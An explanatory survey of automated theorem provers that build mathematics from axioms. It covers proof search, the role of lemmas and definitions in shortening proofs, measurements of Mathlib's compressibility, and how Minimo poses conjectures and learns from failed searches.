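# Theorem provers that build their own mathematics from axioms: how they find lemmas, invent definitions and grow a library

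## What a prover has when it starts from axioms

An automated theorem prover is a computer program that searches for proofs. It works inside a formal system, which has a precise language for writing statements, statements accepted without proof (the axioms), and rules for deriving new statements from earlier ones (the inference rules). A formal proof is a list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier statements by one of the rules. A statement that has such a proof is a theorem.

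Because every step is mechanical, a separate program, the proof checker, can verify a finished proof line by line. This is very useful for machine learning because a learned prover can guess freely, and a correct checker will still not accept a false theorem.

A conjecture is a well-formed statement that has been proposed but not yet proved. A lemma is a proved statement that the prover stores so that later proofs can use it in one step. A definition introduces a new symbol for an expression in the existing vocabulary, as "prime" does for a longer expression about divisors. The lemmas and definitions available to a prover make up its library. People have built large libraries by hand. The best known is Mathlib, the library for Lean, which is a proof assistant (a program for writing and checking formal proofs).

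Most strong provers start with much of this human work, but a prover that starts from axioms has only those axioms and its inference rules. It must come up with its own statements, prove them, and keep the ones that turn out to be useful. So far researchers have tried this only in small formal systems, one of which is small enough to show in full.

### One proof, start to finish

Ota, Osa and Harada (2026), in *Self-Supervised Theorem Discovery in a Formal Axiomatic System*, use a Hilbert system for propositional logic. Propositional logic is the logic of "if", "not", "and" and "or", with letters standing for whole statements, and a Hilbert system is one that relies on a handful of axioms and very few rules. Formulas here contain only letters, the arrow → ("implies") and the symbol ⊥ (falsity). Everything else is shorthand: ¬A, "not A", stands for A → ⊥. There are three axioms:

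- Ax1: A → (B → A)
- Ax2: (A → (B → C)) → ((A → B) → (A → C))
- Ax3: (¬A → ¬B) → (B → A)

Each is a pattern, so any formula can take the place of A, B or C. The only inference rule is modus ponens, which derives Y from X and X → Y. The system is sound (it proves only valid formulas) and complete (it proves every valid formula) for classical propositional logic.

Ota and colleagues turn proving into a series of moves on a stack, a pile of formulas that grows and shrinks at the top. Three of the four possible moves push a copy of an axiom onto the stack. The fourth, MP, applies modus ponens to the top two formulas. The top one must have the form X → Y, and the one beneath it must unify with X, meaning that some substitution for the letters makes the two identical. MP finds the least specific such substitution, removes both formulas, and pushes Y with the substitution applied.

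The target A → A is obvious, but it is not an axiom, so it needs a proof. The sequence Ax1, Ax1, Ax2, MP, MP proves it. In the table, each copy of an axiom has its own letters so that the copies do not get mixed up.

| Action | Substitution | Stack afterwards, bottom to top |
|---|---|---|
| Ax1 | none | P → (Q → P) |
| Ax1 | none | P → (Q → P) ; R → (S → R) |
| Ax2 | none | P → (Q → P) ; R → (S → R) ; (A → (B → C)) → ((A → B) → (A → C)) |
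| MP | R = A, S = B, C = A | P → (Q → P) ; (A → B) → (A → A) |
| MP | P = A, B = Q → A | A → A |

In the first MP step, the left side of Ax2, A → (B → C), has to match R → (S → R). R must therefore be A, S must be B and, because R appears twice, C must also be A. The result is the right side of Ax2 with C replaced by A. In the second MP step, A → B has to match P → (Q → P), so B becomes Q → A. This substitution does not affect the result, because B does not appear in the target, A → A, which is now the only formula on the stack.

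People would not normally explain A → A this way. The proof goes through a formula much longer than A → A itself, and little about A → A suggests which steps to take.

### Why search needs guidance

Completeness guarantees that a proof exists but does not help find it. Three axiom pushes and two MPs can combine in 54 ways (27 choices of axioms times two possible orders for the MPs), and some of those fail because the formulas do not match. With ten axiom pushes, the number is about 287 million. Deciding whether a propositional formula is valid is coNP-complete, and no known method solves such problems quickly in every case. A valid formula also may not have a short proof.

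Learning provers therefore try to make good steps more likely. A policy is a learned model that gives each possible next step a probability. A value function is a learned estimate of how promising a position is, for instance the chance of completing a proof from there. Tree search explores many continuations from the current position, returning most often to those that look best while still trying some it has explored less.

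Kaliszyk, Urban and colleagues (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning of Theorem Proving*, give a formula for that balance. At each point their prover, rlCoP, takes the step with the largest value of

w/n + c · p · √(ln N / n)

where n is how often the search has tried the step, w is the total reward from those tries, p is the policy's probability for it, N is the number of visits to the position before it, and c is a constant. The first term favours steps that have worked out well. The second favours steps that the policy rates as likely but the search has seldom tried. Some provers manage with less: the agent of Ota and colleagues has no value function or tree search, and just samples actions from its policy.

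### The AlphaZero analogy, and where it breaks

The hope of learning mathematics from axioms owes a lot to AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) gave it the rules of each game and a neural network with random parameters. The program played against itself, using tree search to pick its moves. Training then moved the network's value estimates closer to the game results and its policy closer to the search's choices. In chess, it overtook Stockfish, then a world-champion program, after four hours of training. The fully trained version played Stockfish 100 times without losing.

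Axioms and inference rules resemble the rules of a game. If a prover could learn from them the way programs learn games from their rules, it would not depend on the limited supply of human formal proofs and could work in areas that have none. Poesia, Broman and colleagues (2024) give this motivation in *Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation* for Minimo, a prover that learns to pose conjectures as well as prove them.

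A game of chess always begins from the same position, and the rules determine who has won, but a proof search begins from a statement that somebody or something has to supply. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) explain in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* that their prover AlphaProof needed a huge stock of problems because there is no single starting position from which self-play could reach all the others. Poesia and colleagues also point out that the rules of a formal system determine whether a proof is correct but do not determine which conjectures are worth trying to prove.

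Counting theorems cannot fill the gap. Once a prover has any theorem T, Ax1 and modus ponens give B → T, then C → (B → T), and so on forever, and almost all of these true statements are worthless. *What makes a theorem interesting?* (Gangloff, 2026) argues that mathematics aims for a minimal conceptual framework from which existing mathematics can be rebuilt, rather than a record of everything true, which a machine could enumerate. On this view, selecting statements becomes the bottleneck as generating them gets easier.

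So a mathematical AlphaZero needs an objective. McAllester (2020), in *MathZero, the Classification Problem, and Set-Theoretic Type Theory*, proposed classifying concepts, which means listing all the instances of a concept and counting two as the same if they have the same structure. For finite sets, the only structure is the number of elements, so the list has one entry for each natural number. This objective leaves open which concepts to classify first, so the prover still needs a way to decide which ones are worth classifying.

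### Proving, storing and defining

Mathematics also differs from chess in that a mathematician who proves a good lemma in effect gains a new move, whereas AlphaZero has the same legal moves in its millionth game as in its first. Accounts of "self-improving" provers often treat three different abilities as one.

One is proving a given statement, as in the search for A → A above.

Another task is storing proved statements as lemmas. This differs from proving because the prover must judge which statements future proofs will need, and no single proof shows which those are. In the stack system of Ota and colleagues, each stored theorem becomes an extra action that pushes it onto the stack. If the agent stored A → A, later proofs could use it with one action instead of five.

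The third is introducing new symbols. Unlike storing a lemma, this changes the language in which the prover states its conjectures. The stack agent can prove and store facts about the formula (A → (B → ⊥)) → ⊥, which expresses "A and B" in its vocabulary, but it has no action for giving that formula a name, such as the symbol for "and" that people invented.

A system can have one of these abilities without the others. Minimo gets better at proving, but its library doesn't change, so every proof starts from the axioms. *DreamProver* (2026) reports that most provers built on large language models also treat each theorem largely in isolation, and that the lemmas they write tend to fit only one problem. Its agent adds a separate process for collecting lemmas that are useful for other theorems.

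Great strength at proving does not imply the rest either. Gangloff points to two results from 2026, the disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture by an OpenAI model and the formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean by Anthropic's Claude. Both are remarkable, but Gangloff judges that they pursued a fixed objective within a largely fixed conceptual framework.

### What different provers are given

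Researchers use phrases like "from scratch" and "tabula rasa" (blank slate) for quite different starting points. What we can learn about discovery from a result depends heavily on the prover's starting point.

The provers that start with the least, such as Minimo and the agent of Ota and colleagues, have only a set of axioms and a randomly initialized network. Any useful lemma they find did not come from a textbook or a human library, because they never had one. Such lemmas are the cleanest evidence of discovery available, though they come from very elementary mathematics.

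rlCoP adds a human list of problems. Its training set of 2,003 problems comes from the Mizar library, a large collection of formal mathematics written by people. Under the same limit on inference steps, a stripped-down version that chose its steps at random proved 434 of them and a conventional prover of the same family proved 876. After twenty rounds of learning from its own attempts, rlCoP proved 1,235. So a program can learn a lot about proving without seeing a human proof. The experiment tells us little about posing statements, since people had already picked the 2,003 that mattered. (They had also designed by hand the features that the learning algorithm used to describe each position.)

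*TacticZero* (Wu, Walder and colleagues, 2021) describes a prover that learns "from scratch" in the sense that it trains on statements alone, with no human proofs. But it works in HOL4, a proof assistant with a library written by people. Its steps are tactics, small programs that people wrote to carry out moves such as simplification or induction, and it can pass earlier library theorems to those tactics. The part of its network that encodes formulas was also trained beforehand on 4,360 definitions and theorems from the library. TacticZero proved 132 of 268 test theorems, against 112 for the best conventional prover in the comparison. This is good evidence that a program can learn to use a human library, but it doesn't show whether the program could have built one, because people had already chosen which definitions and theorems to include.

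A prover can also be given hand-written rules for forming concepts. *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues, 2025) introduces FERMAT, an environment with nine rules that make definitions and four that make conjectures. One of the nine adds "there exists". Applied to the variable z in "y equals x times z", it produces "x divides y". Defining, conjecturing and proving are separate actions in FERMAT, so it covers the third ability, at least in a limited form. The reward is 1 when the program reaches a concept on a preset list of well-known ones and 0 otherwise. Success therefore shows that the rules can reach familiar concepts and that the search is good at steering towards them, but not that the program would recognize a valuable concept missing from the list. A language model also wrote the scoring functions that guide the search,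 so they are another source of influence from human text.

Provers at the far end start from a language model pretrained on human text, which is the best start for finding out how strong a prover can get. AlphaProof trained on about 300 billion tokens (word fragments) of code and mathematical text, then on some 300,000 proof steps from Mathlib, and then on about 80 million formal problems that another model had translated from a million human-written ones. It solved three of the five non-geometry problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. Most of its skill came from its own practice on the translated problems, so it is more than an imitator. But when such a system comes up with a neat lemma, it is very hard to rule out that some version of the lemma was in the training text, so this start is the worst for finding out where a prover's ideas came from.

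### The human choices inside "bare axioms"

Even a system that starts with very little has more built in than it seems. *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (Marcus, 2018) disputes the claim that AlphaZero and its predecessors learned from a blank slate. Programmers built in the tree search, the structure of the board and the rules, so the systems did not learn these from experience. Marcus suggests asking of any system which algorithms, ways of representing things and knowledge it had before it began learning.

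The agent built by Ota and colleagues starts with a fair amount. Its knowledge consists of three axioms that logicians settled on long ago, and its representation is a stack of formulas. Its algorithms include unification, which helps more than it appears to. To prove A → A, someone working by hand has to think of replacing B with Q → A, with no obvious reason to try it. Unification finds this replacement automatically, so the agent only has to choose which axiom to push onto the stack and when to apply the inference rule. The researchers also decided to keep theorems that are general and that the current policy has trouble proving again.

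Each search attempt also stops after seven actions. With only the three axioms and modus ponens, at most 471 sequences of seven or fewer actions leave a single formula on the stack, so the agent could prove at most 471 theorems. It ends up with tens of thousands, so nearly all of their proofs must use a stored lemma.

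## How lemmas and definitions shorten proofs

Ota and colleagues' agent could not have made up for a missing library by searching longer. If a prover has b options at each step and the shortest proof takes D steps, a blind search must try roughly b^D sequences. A good policy lowers the effective value of b, but the number of sequences still grows exponentially with D. Even with two plausible options per step, a thousand times more computing extends the search by about ten steps.

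Searching forwards from the axioms and backwards from the goal at the same time helps more, since each search covers only half the distance. But this only doubles the length of proof the search can reach, and longer proofs run into the same limit. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman, 2026) concludes that the main way past this limit is to shorten the proofs themselves. Lemmas and definitions both do this, though each addition also gives the search more options to consider.

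### What a lemma saves

A hypothetical library has twenty lemmas. The first takes ten steps to prove, and each later one takes three, two that apply the previous lemma and one that combines the results. Proving all twenty with the library takes 67 steps. A prover that rederives the previous lemma each time it uses it needs 21 steps for the second lemma, 43 for the third and 5,767,167 for the twentieth.

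Naming an intermediate claim shortens a proof only by avoiding repetition. In *Studying proof data with proof theory*, Aryal (2026) gives the condition for a claim that has a proof of size p and that the rest of the argument uses u times. Naming it shortens the whole proof only if (u − 1) · p > u + 1, where the left side is the copying avoided and the right side is the length added by naming and citing the claim. A claim used only once never meets this condition, but it can still make a proof easier to find, because a prover that guesses a good halfway point can replace one search of D steps with two of D/2.

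Logicians study how much longer proofs get without lemmas by studying cut elimination, the removal of lemmas from a proof. A cut is a step that uses a lemma A. If A follows from the assumptions Γ, and C follows from A together with the assumptions Δ, then a cut lets us conclude that C follows from Γ and Δ alone. In the 1930s Gerhard Gentzen introduced the sequent calculus, a formal system whose lines record which conclusions follow from which assumptions. He proved that a mechanical procedure can remove the cuts from any proof in this system.

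Carbone and Semmes show in *Making proofs without Modus Ponens* why removing cuts, the steps that apply lemmas, can make a proof longer. Suppose a proof establishes A once, uses it to get B, uses it again to get C, and concludes "B and C". Removing the cut means repeating the proof of A, once for B and once for C. If that proof has cuts of its own, the copies multiply. The resulting cut-free proof has the subformula property, which means that every formula in it is a piece of the final statement, apart from substitutions for variables. It therefore can't go through a statement more general than its conclusion, as mathematicians very often do when they use lemmas.

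In propositional logic, avoiding cuts can make proofs exponentially larger. Carbone and Semmes give the example of the pigeonhole principle, which guarantees that if n + 1 balls go into n boxes, some box gets at least two. When the principle is written as a propositional statement for each n, it has proofs of size polynomial in n if cuts are allowed, but proofs without cuts need exponential size.

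Predicate logic, which adds "for all" and "there exists", is far worse. Richard Statman and Vladimir Orevkov each found a sequence of provable statements S₁, S₂, S₃ and so on that shows this. *Unsound Inferences Make Proofs Shorter* (2016) uses Statman's sequence, which has these two properties:

- Sᵢ has a proof with cuts whose size is polynomial in i.
- No elementary function of i bounds the size of the smallest cut-free proof of Sᵢ.

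An elementary function is, roughly, one that stays below some fixed-height tower of exponentials, such as 2 to the power 2 to the power 2ⁱ. The cut-free proofs eventually outgrow every such tower. *Proof Theory of Quantifier Shifts* (2026) uses Orevkov's sequence for the same purpose and mentions that Statman's, or another by Pavel Pudlák, would work equally well.

These theorems don't apply directly to a prover that has only lost its library. Cut elimination also removes modus ponens, which the stack agent would keep. Expanding its stored theorems would lengthen a proof at most exponentially, as with the twenty lemmas above, and a cleverer proof might avoid the expansion. The classical results do establish that some theorems can be proved without lemmas in principle but not in practice.

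### A proof too long to write down

The logician George Boolos made the point with a single problem, in a paper called "A Curious Inference". It has five premises:

- f(x, e) = s(e)
- f(e, s(y)) = s(s(f(e, y)))
- f(s(x), s(y)) = f(x, f(s(x), y))
- d(e)
- if d(x), then d(s(x))

The task is to prove d(f(s(s(s(s(e)))), s(s(s(s(e)))))). If we read e as the number 1 and s as "add one", the conclusion becomes d(f(5, 5)). Under this reading, f(1, y) is 2y, f(2, y) is 2 to the power y, and f(3, y) is a tower of y twos. The value of f(4, 4) is already a tower of 65,536 twos.

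The property d holds of 1 and passes from each number to the next, so it holds of f(5, 5). The direct proof applies the last premise once for every number up to f(5, 5). Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and colleagues (2022), in *Who Finds the Short Proof?*, cite Boolos's result that a cut-free first-order proof needs a number of steps comparable to f(5, 5). But in second-order logic, which also allows statements about all sets of objects, the proof fits on a page or two. *Boolos's Curious Inference in Isabelle/HOL*, a machine-checked version, breaks it into fourteen lemmas.

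The short proof uses two definitions. A set is inductive if it contains e and contains s(x) whenever it contains x, and p(x, y) means that f(x, y) belongs to every inductive set. One can then show that the set of all y with p(1, y) is inductive, and that if the set of all y with p(x, y) is inductive, so is the set for x + 1. Applying the second result four times shows that the set for x = 5 is inductive. That set therefore contains 5, which means that f(5, 5) belongs to every inductive set. The things with property d form an inductive set, so f(5, 5) has property d.

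Benzmüller and colleagues gave the problem to automated provers for higher-order logic, which includes second-order logic. Without help, the provers could not solve it. Once the researchers supplied definitions of "inductive" and p, several provers found short proofs, and one of them, E, came up with the necessary lemmas on its own. (*Theory Boolos_Curious_Inference_Automated* names five provers that succeeded with these definitions.)

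The two definitions allowed a search to find the proof, though they added no logical strength. The proof would still be short with both expressions written out in full wherever they occur. In 2022, at least, the provers could discover the lemmas, but people had to think of the concepts.

### What a definition changes

A proper definition only abbreviates an expression in the existing vocabulary. Replacing the new symbol with that expression everywhere translates any proof back into the old vocabulary and turns the definition itself into a triviality of the form "X if and only if X". The enlarged system therefore proves nothing new in the old vocabulary. Logicians call such an addition a conservative extension. Storing a lemma adds no new theorems either, because the lemma already follows from the axioms.

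A definition may use only symbols that already exist. Without this restriction, a prover could define Q as shorthand for "not Q", which would add a contradiction, and in classical logic any statement can be proved from a contradiction.

For a proper example, take the formulas of the stack agent, which contain only letters, → and ⊥. The symbol ↔ ("if and only if") can abbreviate a longer expression:

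A ↔ B stands for ((A → B) → ((B → A) → ⊥)) → ⊥

Both letters appear twice on the right. So (P ↔ Q) ↔ R contains P four times when written out in full, and an expression with ten nested uses of ↔ contains P 1,024 times. Storing a theorem about such a formula as a lemma saves the lines needed to prove it again, but every line that mentions the formula must still include all of it unless a definition abbreviates it.

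Some proofs need both lemmas and definitions to be short. Carbone and Semmes describe one by Robert Solovay about "feasible" numbers. The rules make 0 feasible, along with any number smaller than a feasible one. Adding one to a feasible number gives a feasible number, as does adding or multiplying two feasible numbers. There is no rule for powers. The goal is to prove that an exponential tower of n twos is feasible, and the obvious proof takes an astronomical number of steps.

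Solovay's proof has only on the order of n lines. Let F₀(x) mean that x is feasible, and let Fᵢ(x) mean that for every z, if Fᵢ₋₁(z) then Fᵢ₋₁(z^x). If Fᵢ holds of x and of y, it holds of their product, because raising z to the power x and then to the power y is the same as raising it to the power xy. From this one can prove Fᵢ(2) for every i. Fᵢ(x) and Fᵢ₋₁(2) together give Fᵢ₋₁(2^x), so each step from Fᵢ to Fᵢ₋₁ adds another 2 to the tower of exponents, until F₀ holds of the whole tower.

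However, each Fᵢ contains two copies of Fᵢ₋₁, so F₁₀ written out in full has 1,023 quantifiers ("for every"), and the length doubles with each further step. Without names for these formulas, the proof has few lines, but some are exponentially long.

Expanding the definitions in a proof gives only an upper limit on the length of the shortest proof without them, because a different proof that doesn't use them may be shorter. For propositional logic, nobody knows whether definitions ever shorten proofs by more than a polynomial amount. Barkeshli and colleagues describe this question in terms of Frege systems, the standard textbook calculi, and Extended Frege systems, which also allow definitions in the form of abbreviations. The stack agent works in a Frege system, so the question applies to it directly.

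### A model of compression

*Compression Is All You Need* (Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple mathematical model of how names shorten mathematics. It treats a piece of mathematics as a string of primitive symbols, and a lemma or definition as a macro, which is a new symbol that stands for a longer string. It measures how much a set of macros helps with an expansion function f(s), which is the largest r such that s symbols are enough to write every string of up to r primitives.

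Ordinary place notation is the model case for how definitions shorten expressions. If the only symbol is 1, writing 999 takes 999 ones. With names for ten and a hundred, it takes nine hundreds, nine tens and nine ones, or 27 symbols. Every smaller number takes at most 26, so f(26), the largest number up to which 26 symbols are always enough, is 998. Without the names, f(26) is 26.

Adding names for a thousand, ten thousand and so on continues the pattern. With 26 symbols we can write every number up to 998, and with 35 every number up to 9,998, so each nine extra symbols extend the range about tenfold. In general, with names for the powers of b, the expansion function grows like b^(s/(b − 1)), where s is the number of symbols. This exponential growth requires few names, since the number needed to cover the numbers up to r grows only like log r.

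A bigger vocabulary can make expressions even shorter. If every square number has a name, four symbols are enough to write any whole number, because every whole number is a sum of four squares. But covering the numbers up to r takes about √r names, which is a lot more to remember.

Place notation works because order doesn't matter. A hundred and a ten make the same number as a ten and a hundred. The same holds with n different primitives as long as they commute, meaning only the number of each one counts. This leaves relatively few distinct combinations to write, because the number of combinations of size up to r grows only polynomially in r.

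In the free case, order matters and no two different strings are equal, so there are n^r strings of length r. Aksenov and colleagues prove that if there are at most cℓ^p macros of each length ℓ, for some constants c and p, then f(s) is less than d · s for some constant d. Polynomially many macros therefore give at most a constant-factor gain.

The proof is a counting argument. With s symbols, one can write at most (2e(n + c)d^(p+1))^s different strings of length ds, where e is the base of natural logarithms, but there are n^(ds) strings of that length. Since n^d grows faster than any power of d, n^(ds) exceeds this bound when d is large enough, so some strings of length ds cannot be written with s symbols. One can do better than linear in the free case, but Aksenov and colleagues' construction needs exponentially many macros.

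Aksenov and colleagues argue that the mathematics people do looks more like place notation than like the free case, even though formal proofs are strings in which order matters.

### Measuring Mathlib

To test this, they analysed an October 2025 version of Mathlib, which had about 464,000 elements (mostly definitions, lemmas and theorems). They measured each element in three ways.

Its unwrapped length is its size when everything is expanded down to primitives, which here are basic items of Lean such as "and" or the natural numbers. A primitive has length 1. The length of anything else is the sum of the lengths of the items its statement and proof refer to, counting repeats. A lemma stating that "A and B" implies B refers to primitives seven times, so its unwrapped length is 7. Citing this lemma three times adds 21 to a theorem's unwrapped length.

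An element's wrapped length is the number of tokens in its Lean source code. Aksenov and colleagues preferred this to counting references because a tactic is one token in the source but can generate a great many references. An element's depth is the length of the longest chain of references from it down to a primitive.

They found that unwrapped length roughly doubles with each level of depth, down to a depth of about 300. Median wrapped length stays between about 50 and 120 tokens at almost every depth, so deep entries are about as long to write as shallow ones. The largest unwrapped length is about 10^104, for a theorem in algebraic geometry. Barkeshli and colleagues put that theorem's length before expansion at about 600 lines.

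The figure of 10^104 counts every copy of every lemma separately, though Mathlib stores each lemma once. It shows how quickly reuse compounds, but it comes from one particular proof, and there could be a much shorter proof of the same theorem from the primitives.

Aryal's measurements show that little of this happens inside individual proofs. Of the intermediate claims in Mathlib proofs, 74% are used exactly once, so they organize the argument without shortening it. Sharing repeated pieces could halve the length of only about 2% of the proofs. Aryal counts pieces as repeated only if they are identical, which misses a general lemma applied to different cases. Still, the two sets of results are consistent. The compounding happens mainly between library entries, where one theorem builds on another, and real proofs are far from the extremes that Boolos and Statman constructed.

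### Is human mathematics the compressible part?

On this basis, Aksenov and colleagues argue that human mathematics is a thin, compressible region within formal mathematics, by which they mean all valid deductions. This is right only if most of formal mathematics is hard to compress, unlike human mathematics.

There is a good case that lemmas and definitions cannot greatly shorten the proofs in much of formal mathematics. Examples are theorems stating that some large, patternless propositional formula can never be true. Researchers believe that for typical formulas of this kind, the shortest proofs are exponentially long, in effect a check of every case, whatever definitions are used. Aksenov and colleagues base this on the assumption that P ≠ NP. Strictly, the relevant assumption is the stronger one that NP ≠ coNP, because short proofs for all propositional tautologies would make those two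 classes equal, as Carbone and Semmes explain. Most complexity theorists believe both assumptions.

The evidence about human mathematics is weaker, partly because Mathlib fits the model only loosely. For the named powers in place notation, the model predicts no relationship between wrapped and unwrapped length, but in Mathlib each extra token of wrapped length goes with about 0.4 more doublings of unwrapped length. Aksenov and colleagues suggest that Mathlib contains a mixture of true macros and ordinary elements. They regard telling the two apart as a central open problem. When they counted only definition-like elements as macros, they got little compression.

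The choice of Mathlib may also have affected the result. Aryal points out that reviewers shorten and rewrite proofs before accepting them, and that contributors state lemmas in general form so that others can use them. People who write a library this way will split up long proofs, which by itself could keep wrapped length nearly constant. It is also not very surprising to find a lot of reuse in Mathlib, because people selected and edited its contents for reuse. A proper test would need a comparison group of theorems that nobody had selected.

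Aryal provides a partial comparison by measuring, within single proofs, how much of the compression available from naming repeated pieces the author achieves. For proofs that call no automation, the figure is 86% in Mathlib, 82% in human research projects outside it, and 55% in a library of AI-written proofs from OpenAI. The small gap between the two human groups suggests that Mathlib's editing is not the main cause of its high figure, although the outside group consists of only 11 compiled projects from two research efforts. The larger gap between the human and AI-written proofs suggests that how compressed a body of mathematics looks depends on who wrote it as well as on the subject.

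The thesis may also fit some fields of mathematics less well than others. Barkeshli and colleagues remark that papers in parts of analysis can run to 100 pages, while 10 are often enough in algebra, and that it seems harder to build a self-contained structure of reusable lemmas in analysis. Experts in such fields may rely on patterns of argument that they recognize but have never stated formally. If so, some highly valued mathematics compresses poorly, at least through lemmas and definitions.

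This is only a remark, and some examples count against it. Carbone and Semmes discuss the John–Nirenberg theorem, a result in analysis whose proof repeatedly applies one lemma to its own output. One of the more extreme entries in Mathlib also comes from analysis, and its 9 tokens unwrap to about 2 × 10^54 primitives. Repeating the Mathlib measurements field by field would be a good way to test how far the remark holds.

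The most serious difficulty with using compressibility to guide a prover is that worthless mathematics can also be highly compressible. Let T₀ be the theorem A → A, let T₁ be "T₀ and T₀", let T₂ be "T₁ and T₁", and so on. Each theorem is true, takes a few symbols to write and has a one-line proof from the previous one. Unwrapped length doubles at each level while wrapped length stays the same, just as in Mathlib, and after about 345 levels this library would match Mathlib's maximum unwrapped length of 10^104.

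## Posing statements, proving them and learning from failure

Even before it has learned anything, a prover that starts from axioms needs a way to pose statements worth more than T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on.

A fixed list of human statements helps a prover improve only for a while. *Designing Game of Theorems* (2019) describes a hypothetical competition in which provers attempt 100 theorems from a human library plus Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Training would produce a prover that can handle the 100 theorems, but progress would then stall because no small improvement makes a visible difference on Goldbach. To keep learning, the prover would need statements of intermediate difficulty, which the list lacks.

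Minimo, a system by Poesia and colleagues, is designed to generate these statements itself. A neural network that starts with random parameters writes a batch of conjectures, then guides the search for a proof of each one. The searches, including many that fail, provide training data for both tasks, and the cycle repeats.

### Conjectures from an untrained network

Minimo uses constrained decoding, which limits the network at each step to symbols that can still lead to a well-formed statement. Without this limit, a random network would produce almost nothing but gibberish.

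Types determine which symbols those are. In a typed formal language, every expression has a type, such as "natural number" or "proposition", and every symbol has a rule for the types it takes and produces. Addition takes two natural numbers and produces another. Equality takes two expressions of the same type and produces a proposition.

Suppose the network is writing a conjecture about arithmetic. The whole conjecture has to be a proposition, so the network can start with "=", which leaves two gaps for natural numbers. It can fill the first gap with a number, a variable it has already introduced, or "+", which opens two more gaps. It can't use another "=" there, because that would put a proposition where a number has to go. If it chooses "+" and fills the remaining gaps with 2, 1 and 0, it has written 2 + 1 = 0.

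This conjecture is well formed but false. Types ensure that statements are well formed, but the network still has to learn which of them are true and worth proving. It can learn this because it chooses among the permitted symbols using its own probabilities, so training changes which conjectures it generates.

### Difficulty as seen by the policy

Minimo then tries to prove each conjecture by tree search, using the network as both policy and value function. Each search can expand at most 1,000 positions.

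If the search succeeds, Minimo measures the statement's difficulty by the log-likelihood of the proof, which is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities that the policy gave to each step. For a two-step proof whose steps had probabilities 0.5 and 0.1, the whole proof has probability 0.05 and a log-likelihood of about −3.0. Lower values mean harder statements, in the sense that the policy was less likely to produce the proof by itself.

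Minimo labels the 10% of proved statements with the lowest values "hard", the next 40% "easy" and the remaining 50% "trivial". It trains the network to write each statement after its label. To get the next batch of conjectures, it gives the network the label "hard", and the network writes a statement to follow it.

This design has two advantages. Only proved statements have a log-likelihood, so a false conjecture can't be labelled "hard", however long the prover searches for a proof. The cutoffs are also relative, so they change as the prover improves, and a statement that was hard in the first round may count as trivial by the fourth. But with relative cutoffs, a tenth of the proved statements will always count as hard, even if all of them are easy, so the labels alone can't show whether the system is making progress.

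### What a failed search has proved

Most statements an untrained network generates are false or too hard for it to prove, so most early proof searches fail. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the system learns very little from these failures because they earn no reward.

Andrychowicz and colleagues introduced a remedy called hindsight experience replay in 2017. If a robot arm misses its target, its movements still show how to reach the place where it ended up. Training can replace the original goal with that place and count the attempt as a success. *Proving Theorems using Incremental Learning and Hindsight Experience Replay* (2021) applied this idea to theorem proving, and Minimo later applied it to whole search trees.

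Poesia and colleagues illustrate it with the false conjecture 2 + 1 = 0. In terms of the usual axioms for addition, n + 0 = n and n + s(m) = s(n + m), where s means "add one", it works like this:

1. The search sets out to prove 2 + 1 = 0.
2. Since 1 is s(0), the second axiom gives 2 + 1 = s(2 + 0). The first axiom turns this into s(2), which is 3. The search has now derived 2 + 1 = 3.
3. The search runs out of expansions without reaching its goal, as it must.
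4. Relabelling goes back through the tree, finds the position where the search derived 2 + 1 = 3, and makes this the goal.
5. The path to that position is now a complete proof of the new goal. Any steps that 2 + 1 = 3 doesn't depend on can go.

This gives the prover a worked example that shows which step to take at each position when the goal is 2 + 1 = 3. It also gives the conjecturer a true statement, with a proof whose log-likelihood determines whether the statement counts as hard, easy or trivial. A single failed search can produce many such statements, because its tree contains many derived facts. They probably help the conjecturer more than the prover at the start, when few of the conjecturer's own proposals are both true and interesting.

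Dong and Ma (2025), in *STP*, argue that a statement recovered from a failed attempt is most likely easier than the one the prover was attempting, so the difficulty of the original statements still limits what the prover can learn. This is a good objection to relabelling on a fixed list of problems, but it is weaker against Minimo, where recovered statements also affect which conjectures the network writes next.

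*Hindsight Task Relabelling* (2021) describes how relabelling creates an implicit curriculum. At first the substituted goals are ones that random behaviour can reach, and over time they get closer to the goals the designers care about. Minimo has no such goals. Its curriculum moves towards whatever is difficult for the current policy, and nothing in the loop steers it towards what a mathematician would find valuable.

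### Five rounds of self-training

Poesia and colleagues tested Minimo in propositional logic, arithmetic and group theory, the study of operations that can always be undone, such as addition of whole numbers. They ran five iterations with batches of 200 conjectures, and repeated the experiment with three random seeds. In a full run, the agent posed about 1,000 conjectures and performed at most a million expansions, which is very little for modern machine learning.

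The proofs got longer over the five iterations. Because the difficulty labels were relative, the researchers also scored proofs from different iterations with the same saved copies of the policy, and by this fixed standard the later conjectures were harder. The agent also got better at proving. Without relabelling, it learned considerably less about both proving and conjecturing from the same number of searches.

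A system that poses its own problems could get better at solving them by learning quirks in how it poses them. So Poesia and colleagues also tested the agents on human-written statements that were not used in training. The logic problems were theorems from Stephen Kleene's textbook *Introduction to Metamathematics*, and the arithmetic problems were ten levels of the Natural Number Game, which teaches people Lean by having them prove basic facts about whole numbers. The agents solved more of these problems as they trained on their own conjectures.

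This is the most important result in the experiment because it shows that skill gained on self-made statements carries over to ones that people chose. The size of the improvement is less certain than its existence, because with ten levels a single extra success raises the score by ten percentage points. The result concerns only proving, so it doesn't show that the agent's own conjectures were good mathematics.

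### Longer instead of deeper

Minimo's conjectures get harder mainly by getting longer. Poesia and colleagues give an example from group theory that took the agent nine steps to prove, but its difficulty comes more from the length of the statement than from any new idea. In *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, Chen and Li (2026) also point out that Minimo tends to produce longer and more complicated conjectures rather than deeper ones.

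The difficulty measure is partly responsible, because log-likelihood adds up over the steps and enough routine steps will outweigh a single surprising one. A proof with nine routine steps, each with probability 0.7, has a log-likelihood of about −3.2. It therefore counts as harder than the two-step proof above, which scored −3.0 even though one of its steps had a probability of only 0.1.

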